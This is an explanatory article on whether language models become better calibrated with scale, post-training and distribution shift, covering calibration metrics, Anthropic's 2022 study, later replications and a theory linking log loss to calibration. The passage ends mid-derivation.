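# Do AI systems become better calibrated as they grow, and does calibration survive post-training and unfamiliar data?

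## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days when it forecast a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days when it forecast 80%, and likewise for other probabilities. The idea developed in meteorology, and researchers now apply it to AI systems. If a calibrated system gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, it should get about 700 of them right. A single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated one gets about three in ten of its 70% answers wrong.

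In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGIs are artificial general intelligences), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent, rational agents would ever act in a way that leaves them all worse off than they could be. One argument is that very capable AI agents would not, because their beliefs would be accurate, so they would not get into a damaging conflict by misjudging each other. This assumes that AI systems become calibrated as they become more capable, which researchers can test on existing systems.

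The assumption has four steps:

1. Training a system to predict rewards calibration.
2. Larger models come closer to calibration than smaller ones do.
3. Later training, after the prediction stage, preserves it.
4. It carries over to unfamiliar questions, meaning questions unlike the data on which developers trained or adjusted the system. The technical name for that difference is distribution shift.

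Each of these could hold while the next one fails.

Developers build a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by first training a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on example answers to requests, so that it responds to a question where a base model might simply continue the text. Preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), pushes the model toward answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Reasoning training, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*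 that post-training often harms calibration.

### The reliability diagram

As a formula, calibration requires that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the system gave, and $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With a language model, the event is usually that the model's own answer is correct, and the model's confidence is the probability it gives to that event.

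Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and few answers share exactly the same value, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints an early example from 1920, in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A reliability diagram plots each bin's probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

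Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It gives 60% confidence to the other 100, and 60 of those are right. Its reliability diagram has two points, one on the diagonal for the 60% answers and one well below it, at a height of 0.7, for the 90% answers. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, meaning that confidence is higher than accuracy, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

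### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, each bin holds half of the answers and the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The best possible value is 0. The calculation needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, which most benchmarks already supply. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent model reports.

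ECE has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. To show the direction, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models, also reports the average of confidence minus correctness. In the example, this is 0.75 − 0.65 = +0.10, and the positive value means overconfidence.

A bigger problem with ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. Suppose the example had 80 correct answers out of the 100 given at 90% confidence, and 70 out of the 100 given at 60%. With a bin for each group, both gaps are 0.10, so ECE is 0.10. With all 200 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. Very narrow bins can instead make ECE too high. If every answer has its own bin, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or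 1, and a forecaster who gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin gets an ECE of 0.5 despite being calibrated.

Most researchers use ten bins of equal width; others use bins that each hold the same number of answers. Neither choice has much theory behind it, and on small samples the choice can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for one set of rain forecasts at Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams were drastically different. They propose an algorithm that merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises, so that the data determine the bins.

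ECE also depends on which probabilities are counted. On a multiple-choice question, a model gives a probability to every option, and a researcher can score all of them or only the highest. Suppose each of the 200 questions had four options and the model split its leftover probability evenly among the three it did not choose. Where the model gave its chosen answer 90%, each rejected option had a probability of 0.033 but was right 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067. Where it gave its chosen answer 60%, each rejected option had a probability of 0.133 and was right 13.3% of the time, so there was no gap. Across all 800 option probabilities, ECE is 0.05, half the figure for the top answers alone, although the model and its answers are the same. An ECE over all options should therefore never be compared with an ECE over top answers.

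Silva Filho and colleagues warn that many authors check calibration only for the top answer, without noting that this is a much weaker requirement than calibration of the whole set of probabilities. Checking each option separately can also miss miscalibrated top answers. They construct a set of 40 predictions in which every option is calibrated on its own, but only 7 of the 20 predictions with a top probability of 0.4 are right, rather than the 8 that calibration requires.

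### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original 1950 version summed over all outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event, so published scores are not always on the same scale. In the example, a right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The 90% group averages 0.25, the 60% group averages 0.24, and the overall Brier score is 0.245.

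What recommends the Brier score is that a forecaster cannot improve it, on average, by reporting anything other than what it believes. Suppose that the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the one before it is zero only when $p = q$. Dimitriadis and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the report equals the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is a standard training objective for neural networks. Right-or-wrong scoring is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50%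 the report falls, so someone who believes 60% loses nothing by reporting 99%.

The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$, and let $\bar{q}$ be the accuracy over all of them, the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the identity above to each group and then rewrites the weighted sum of the $q_k(1-q_k)$ terms as the base rate's own spread minus the variation between groups. The result is

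$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - p_k)^2$, is the squared calibration gap averaged over the answers. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (\bar{q} - q_k)^2$, measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and so how well a user can judge from the confidence which answers to trust. Uncertainty, $\bar{q}(1-\bar{q})$, is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate.

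In the example, reliability is half of 0.2², or 0.02. The base rate is 130 out of 200, or 0.65, and the two groups lie 0.05 on either side of it, so resolution is 0.05², or 0.0025. Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

If the model had ignored the questions and given 65% to every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.2275, lower and so better than the score it got, and its ECE would have been zero. This constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful if it beats the constant one, which happens when its resolution is greater than its reliability. The model in the example fails this test because its resolution is 0.0025 and its reliability is 0.02. Relabeling every 90% as 70%,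 the rate at which those answers were right, would reduce reliability to zero and leave resolution unchanged, so the model would just beat the constant forecast.

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it stands (90% and 60%) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| Same model, 90% relabelled 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

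Brier scores can mislead when compared across models, because each model is scored on predicting whether its own answers are correct. Each model therefore has its own base rate and its own uncertainty term. A program that guesses at random among four options and gives 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. That score beats every row of the table, although the program gets only a quarter of its answers right.

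### Ranking ability

The last column of the table is a measure of ranking alone. AUROC (short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a random correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and the two tie in 4,500, so AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.555. The model barely sorts its right answers from its wrong ones.

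AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Relabelling 90% as 70% left it unchanged, and halving every confidence would too, though that would make ECE much worse. If a model has a high AUROC but a poor ECE, a correction fitted on a few hundred marked answers may be enough to fix the ECE. A low AUROC is harder to fix, because relabelling cannot add information that the confidences never contained.

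### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

Suppose it rains on 100 days out of 200. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on 100 days, and it rains on 90 of them; she gives 10% on the other 100 days, and it rains on 10. Both are calibrated, because events happen exactly as often as their probabilities imply, yet their forecasts differ by 40 points every day. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives a more extreme pair: a forecaster who always gives 50%, and one with a crystal ball who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right.

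The second forecaster has more information. On the days when the first forecaster gives 50%, her forecasts of 90% and 10% average 50%, so you can't tell from his record alone that he is missing something. You can tell by checking his forecasts on only the days when she gave 90%, because it rained on nine in ten of those days. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) discusses tests of this kind, which compare two forecasters, and points out that data do not determine a unique probability for an individual event.

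This is a gap in the argument about conflict, and it would remain even if all four steps held. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two parties dividing $100 who can also fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. Suppose instead that one party relies on the forecaster who always gives 50%, and the other relies on the better-informed forecaster, who on this occasion gives that second party a 90% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to the first party and $70 to the second. That adds up to the whole $100, so no split is better for both than fighting, even though both forecasters are calibrated.

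Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that fully rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities, so a disagreement like this one must come from private information. The parties could share what they know and settle, but they also have reasons to bluff. Fearon's explanation relies mainly on this incentive, which calibration does not remove.

### Three readings of a language model's confidence

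A weather forecaster states a probability, but with a language model the researcher has to choose where to get one, and there are three usual sources.

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen option's letter, usually rescaled so that the permitted letters' probabilities sum to 1. For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities gives lower scores as length increases, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.87, and neither is obviously the probability that the answer is true.

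To measure sampled confidence, researchers ask a model the same question many times and calculate the share of answers that have the same meaning. If 14 of 20 answers name the same city, even in different words, sampled confidence in that city is 70%. This method requires many runs but no access to the model's internals.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is the only one of the three an ordinary user sees.

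Token probability, sampling and stated confidence can disagree because they measure different things. Token probability applies to a particular wording. If "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" are both right, they split the probability, and each looks less certain than the model's overall confidence in that answer. Sampling fixes this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. But a model that has learned a common error will repeat it in every sample, and as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, consistency does not guarantee correctness. Stated confidence is itself generated text, and it follows patterns common in text, such as the use of round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. The stated figures were frequently multiples of 5%, while fewer than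 1% of the token probabilities were. The token probabilities also tended to be higher. The two had similar ECE, though stated confidence often did slightly better.

It is hard to tell from the labels which reading a study used. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" to mean the model's probabilities over the digits of its own stated confidence, and "self-consistency" to mean the average stated confidence among the samples that agree with the majority. Both combine the readings above.

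The token probability a model gives an answer can shift with the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong mark fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. AUROC rose too, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked and did not just rescale their probabilities. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, between the two. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt determined whether token probability or stated confidence had the better ECE. The choice of ECE formula mattered far less, changing the gap between the two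 measures by at most 0.027.

Measured by token probability, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. These models were small, mostly of seven to nine billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones of up to 72 billion.

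## Anthropic's 2022 study of four model sizes

The claim that language models become better calibrated as they grow comes largely from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They found that larger models' token probabilities matched their accuracy more closely than smaller models' did. The builders of BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, had already reported the same trend. The Anthropic study added a question format in which the largest models were well calibrated, and it tested whether a model can predict when its own answers are right.

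### The multiple-choice test

The study used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They shared one design and trained on 850 billion tokens, so size was the main difference between them. The authors tested them on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench and on four other question sets:

- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects.
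- TruthfulQA, questions that invite a common misconception.
- QuALITY, questions about long passages.
- LogiQA, logic problems.

The prompt labeled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter, so its confidence was the token probability of that letter. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model writes out the chosen option in full. One reason is that the probability of a written answer, unlike that of a letter, is split among different wordings.

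Anthropic's researchers sorted answers into ten bins with equal numbers in each. They computed ECE from only the model's most probable answer to each question, though their reliability diagrams use the probabilities of all the options. ECE fell in almost all cases as the models grew, and it also fell when the prompt included five solved questions from the same task. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, which is hard for language models.

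Accuracy also rose with size, but ECE had no noticeable correlation with accuracy across BIG Bench tasks. Better calibration therefore doesn't seem to follow simply from getting more answers right. A model that gave the same high confidence on every task would have had its worst ECE on the tasks where it was least accurate, so the lack of a correlation suggests that confidence was lower on the harder tasks.

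### What broke calibration

Replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and putting 20 solved questions in the prompt did not help. The new option requires a model to judge whether each listed answer is right, rather than only compare the answers with each other, and the models were much worse at this.

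In a more direct test, the researchers then showed a model one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. With answers taken from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

The results were worse when a model judged its own answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, its probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Judging its own answers may be harder because a model tends to write answers that it finds plausible. Models of every size also judged answers from models of every size, and answers from smaller models were always easier to classify as right or wrong.

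Adding 20 solved examples made the judgments reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the models could already rank their answers fairly well and mainly needed their confidence levels corrected. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped. The solved examples came from the same test as the questions, though, so these results are weak evidence about calibration on unfamiliar data.

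Some of the small models' good calibration in this part of the study was trivial. On the hardest tasks, such as programming and school mathematics, they got almost every question wrong and gave nearly every answer a low probability of being right, which is again close to the constant forecast. The larger models did better. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model judged more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

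### Training a model to predict what it knows

The authors also wanted a confidence that comes before any answer: the probability that the model will get a given question right. They called it P(IK), for "I know". They trained models to produce it as follows:

1. They took a question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and sampled 30 answers from the base model.
2. They marked each answer right or wrong. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training data.
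3. They added an extra output to the model, which gives a single probability after the model has read the question. They then trained the whole model, including the new output, on these labels with the logarithmic score.
4. They tested the result on new trivia questions and on other kinds of task.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so with 20 labels of one kind and 10 of the other, the model scores best by giving the first kind a probability of 2/3. The training therefore teaches the model to predict what share of its own sampled answers would be right, which is a little different from knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

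On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger models and less so in the smallest. The authors then applied the trivia-trained output to four other kinds of task. LAMBADA asks for the missing word in a passage, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The other two were arithmetic and writing Python functions. For comparison, they trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together, but not on GSM8K. The results for the largest model were:

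| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The worst result was on LAMBADA. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low probabilities to nearly all the questions, including the many it could answer, and its Brier score was 0.431. Assigning 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Training on all four tasks lowered the model's score to 0.108.

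On arithmetic, ranking carried over from trivia but calibration did not. The trivia-trained output ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.864. But its Brier score was worse on arithmetic because its probabilities were at the wrong level, and training on arithmetic lowered that score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python, AUROC generally rose with model size, even though the models had trained only on trivia. Calibration on these tasks also tended to improve with size, but it remained very poor on LAMBADA.

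Four of the five tests in the table were part of the training on four tasks, so the improvement from that training is not evidence that calibration transfers. Only GSM8K was unfamiliar in both training setups. On GSM8K, the broader training raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 but did not simply improve calibration, since the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The drop in its Brier score is also less meaningful than it seems, because the model got most GSM8K questions wrong and giving every answer a low probability already scores well.

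The Brier scores are also hard to read as pure measures of calibration, because Anthropic scored a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. A perfect P(IK) of 2/3 on a question with 20 right answers out of 30 is therefore scored as an error of (1 − 2/3)², or 0.11.

P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information, even though the training data contained only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it gave 78%. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), and showing more of a good hint generally raised it further. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it too, but less than good hints did.

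It is less clear that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows rather than how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only the other did. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore reflects some knowledge specific to each model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

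### One temperature for a preference-trained model

Almost all of the study concerns base models, but the authors also ran a quick experiment on a model that Anthropic had preference-trained to be helpful and harmless. It looked very badly calibrated. They then applied a temperature, a single number $T$ that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

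A temperature above 1 flattens the model's probabilities. At $T = 2.5$, the value used in the study, an option's probability falls from 97% to about 68% if the other three options had 1% each. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. This one value largely fixed calibration on three question sets, which suggests that preference training had made the model's probabilities too extreme in much the same way on all three.

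"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" says that preference training is likely to push a model toward whatever earns the most reward, and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. The paper also notes a limit of the whole study. A base model learns to imitate human writing, so the study cannot separate predicting the truth from predicting what people say. Its results are therefore little guide to cases where an advanced system knows something that people do not.

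### Has the trend held?

Later work has confirmed that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size. On other measures, small base models are often already well calibrated, or size makes little difference.

The clearest early replication was *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used Pythia, a family of eight base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. ECE on MMLU fell steadily with size. Other model families mostly showed the same pattern, though Meta's first LLaMA models had outliers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among the base models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, ECE based on token probability fell from 0.546 at 0.6 billion parameters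 to 0.270 at 14 billion.

An ECE of 0.270 is still very poor. This may be partly because of how Tao and colleagues measured confidence. Their prompt asked for a short explanation before the answer, and they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, so the score mostly reflects how predictable the explanation's wording was. Anthropic's researchers had used only the probability of the answer letter. The gains also levelled off among the larger Qwen3 models.

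ECE can also fall just because accuracy rises toward a fixed level of confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested stated confidence and found this pattern, with the median staying between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size. A model like this would become overconfident again as soon as the questions got harder, so its lower ECE would not support the argument about capable agents.

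The Pythia models improved in the opposite way. Their accuracy on MMLU was barely above chance at every size, and ECE fell because the larger models were less confident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. A more modest reading is that they spread their probability more evenly over the options when guessing. That is better than guessing with high confidence, but it doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

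The trend disappears on open-ended questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, measured sampled confidence in base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 50 answers to each question. The questions came from two mathematics sets and two sets of factual questions. When the base models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first, there was no correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated. (The authors used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often do not publish how they trained their models.)

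Nakkiran and colleagues note that the earlier findings of improvement with size came from multiple-choice questions. The difference may arise because small models have trouble with that format. To answer with a letter, a model has to connect each letter to an option and put its probability on the right one, whereas writing a short answer is closer to ordinary text prediction. Anthropic's results fit this explanation, since changing only the format changed how well calibrated the models were, but none of these studies tested it directly.

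Size also matters little for next-token prediction, the task that base models train on. Zhu and colleagues found an ECE below 0.1 on ordinary text at every size of Pythia, with only a minor difference between the smallest and largest models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports much lower figures, between 0.44 and 1.64 percentage points, for Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

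They also tested calibration without bins. They fitted a correction that used only a model's probabilities, and measured how much it lowered the logarithmic score on new text. If a model is calibrated, no such correction can lower the score on average. Across 45 public base models, the reduction was always less than 0.34% of the original score. The simplest correction lowered the score by about 0.018% for both the 14-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models.

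Size did matter among the very small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained to predict text one character at a time. The gain from correction was between 0.007 and 0.009 bits per byte of text at 0.8 million parameters, but less than 0.0004 at 170 million. This suggests that next-token calibration improves with scale, but mostly at sizes far below those of any model in the Anthropic study. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a gain shows a model is miscalibrated by at least that much, but the lack of one could also mean that the correction was too simple to find the error.

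All of these tests give the model text or questions written by people. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied base models continuing from their own output. They compared the average improbability a model assigns to the tokens of its own text with the average it assigns to the tokens of human text. The two should match if the model's probabilities are right. The average was higher for the model's own text, and the gap grew as the text got longer, because every slightly odd token became part of the input for the next prediction. In this sense, the model's own output is a kind of unfamiliar data.

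Larger models were only slightly better at this. Cao and colleagues tested four families with up to 72 billion parameters and fitted a power law, in which the gap is proportional to model size raised to some exponent. For the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent was about −0.13 on Wikipedia articles and stories, and about −0.35 on code. At those rates, shrinking the gap to a tenth would take a model about 50 million times larger for prose and about 700 times larger for code. For the two older families, the gap on prose hardly changed with size.

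## Why predicting text can produce calibration: Apple's 2025 theory and its test

The smallest base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were already well calibrated on open-ended questions, so something other than size must produce that calibration. They propose that it comes from how developers train base models. Their explanation concerns the first step of the argument about capable agents, that a system trained to predict is rewarded for being calibrated.

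### The correction argument

Developers train a base model by applying the logarithmic score, usually called log loss, to each token of the training text. This score is strictly proper, so a model would do best by giving the true probabilities, which are calibrated. But no real model gets close to the true probabilities, so a trained model could still be badly calibrated.

Logistic regression, a method that fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data, shows how this can happen. The developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, write in its user guide that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it directly optimizes log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Each case has one measurement, x, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for the half of cases that are "no" and from −1 to 3 for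 the half that are "yes". Every case below −1 is therefore a "no", every case above 1 is a "yes", and those in between are half and half. The best logistic curve gives about 81% at x = 1, but the true rate is 50% just below that point and 100% just above it. Predicting 50% for every case would be calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has a lower log loss because it separates the cases better.

The curve's log loss would fall if someone relabelled its outputs, changing everything between 19% and 81% to 50% and everything outside that range to 0% or 100%. Logistic regression can't make this correction itself because it can only produce S-shaped curves. Błasiok and colleagues prove that miscalibration always leaves a correction of this kind available. For a strictly proper loss $\ell$, a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if

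$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every function } \kappa : [0,1] \to [0,1],$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\kappa$ is any rule for relabelling the predictor's probabilities. The proof is short. If the predictor is calibrated, events to which it gives probability $v$ happen a fraction $v$ of the time, and a proper loss is lowest when the report is $v$, so no relabelling helps. If it is not calibrated, replacing each $v$ by the rate at which those events actually happen lowers the loss.

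Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. Relabelling 70% as 60% lowers its log loss by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

per question. If training continued until no simple correction could lower the loss, the model wouldn't have this fault. The incentive is weak for small errors, though. If 68% of the answers were right, the gain would be only about 0.0009, because it shrinks roughly with the square of the gap.

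Real models are never perfectly optimized, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gradual corrections, which adjust similar confidences by similar amounts. They measure miscalibration with smooth calibration error, which avoids bins:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))]$$

Here $\eta$ is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its input. It weights some confidence levels more than others, and the measure uses whichever weighting exposes the largest error. Let the gap be the most that a gradual correction can lower the Brier score. Then

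$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

If no gradual correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for log loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the same logic to test next-token probabilities, measuring how much a fitted correction lowered log loss on new text.

Unlike logistic regression, a neural network with enough layers can represent such a correction itself. Błasiok and colleagues prove a limit on how much such corrections can still help after an idealized kind of training, which finds the model with the lowest sum of squared loss and $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity. If correcting a model adds at most 1 to its complexity, no correction can lower the trained model's squared loss by more than $\lambda$, since training would otherwise have chosen the corrected model. *$L_2$-Regularized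 Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends this line of work to training that penalizes large parameters.

In practice, developers train networks by many small adjustments, and there is only a conjecture about why this would produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if a simple correction could improve a network's predictions, training would already have found it, because the correction would also be a simple adjustment to the network. They describe this argument as informal and speculative.

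This argument concerns the loss on new data, which training does not always lower. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers tend to watch the error rate instead and often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues think this difference is why some image classifiers are severely overconfident while the base language models they tested were not.

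### Calibration of meaning

Log loss applies to tokens, but a user wants to know whether an answer is true. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use sampled confidence. The model's confidence is the share of its 50 answers to each question that fall in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* had already defined confidence in essentially the same way.

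Take the question "What is the capital of France?" and suppose the 50 answers are:

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" (20), "It's Paris" (10), "The capital of France is Paris" (5) | 35 | 70% |
| Rome | "Rome" (10) | 10 | 20% |
| Berlin | "Berlin" (5) | 5 | 10% |

The model's answer is Paris, with 70% confidence, although no single wording makes up more than 40% of the answers. The model is calibrated in this sense if the largest group is right about 70% of the time across all the questions where it contains about 70% of the answers.

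For mathematics questions with short or step-by-step answers, the authors extracted the final answer with a simple program. For the other combinations of question and answer type, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracted the core answer from each response. On the factual questions, it also judged which answers meant the same thing. Its mistakes can therefore affect the measured confidence.

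### From tokens to meanings

Ordinary training makes no explicit use of meanings, so it is not obvious that log loss would calibrate a model's confidence in them. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation has three steps, and they fully prove only the first.

The first link connects calibration of meaning to log loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in Paris, but its top answers at that confidence level are right only 60% of the time. To correct it, one can lower the probability of every wording of Paris by the same factor and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In general, for a question $x$ whose largest group has a share $c$, the corrected probability of an answer $z$ is

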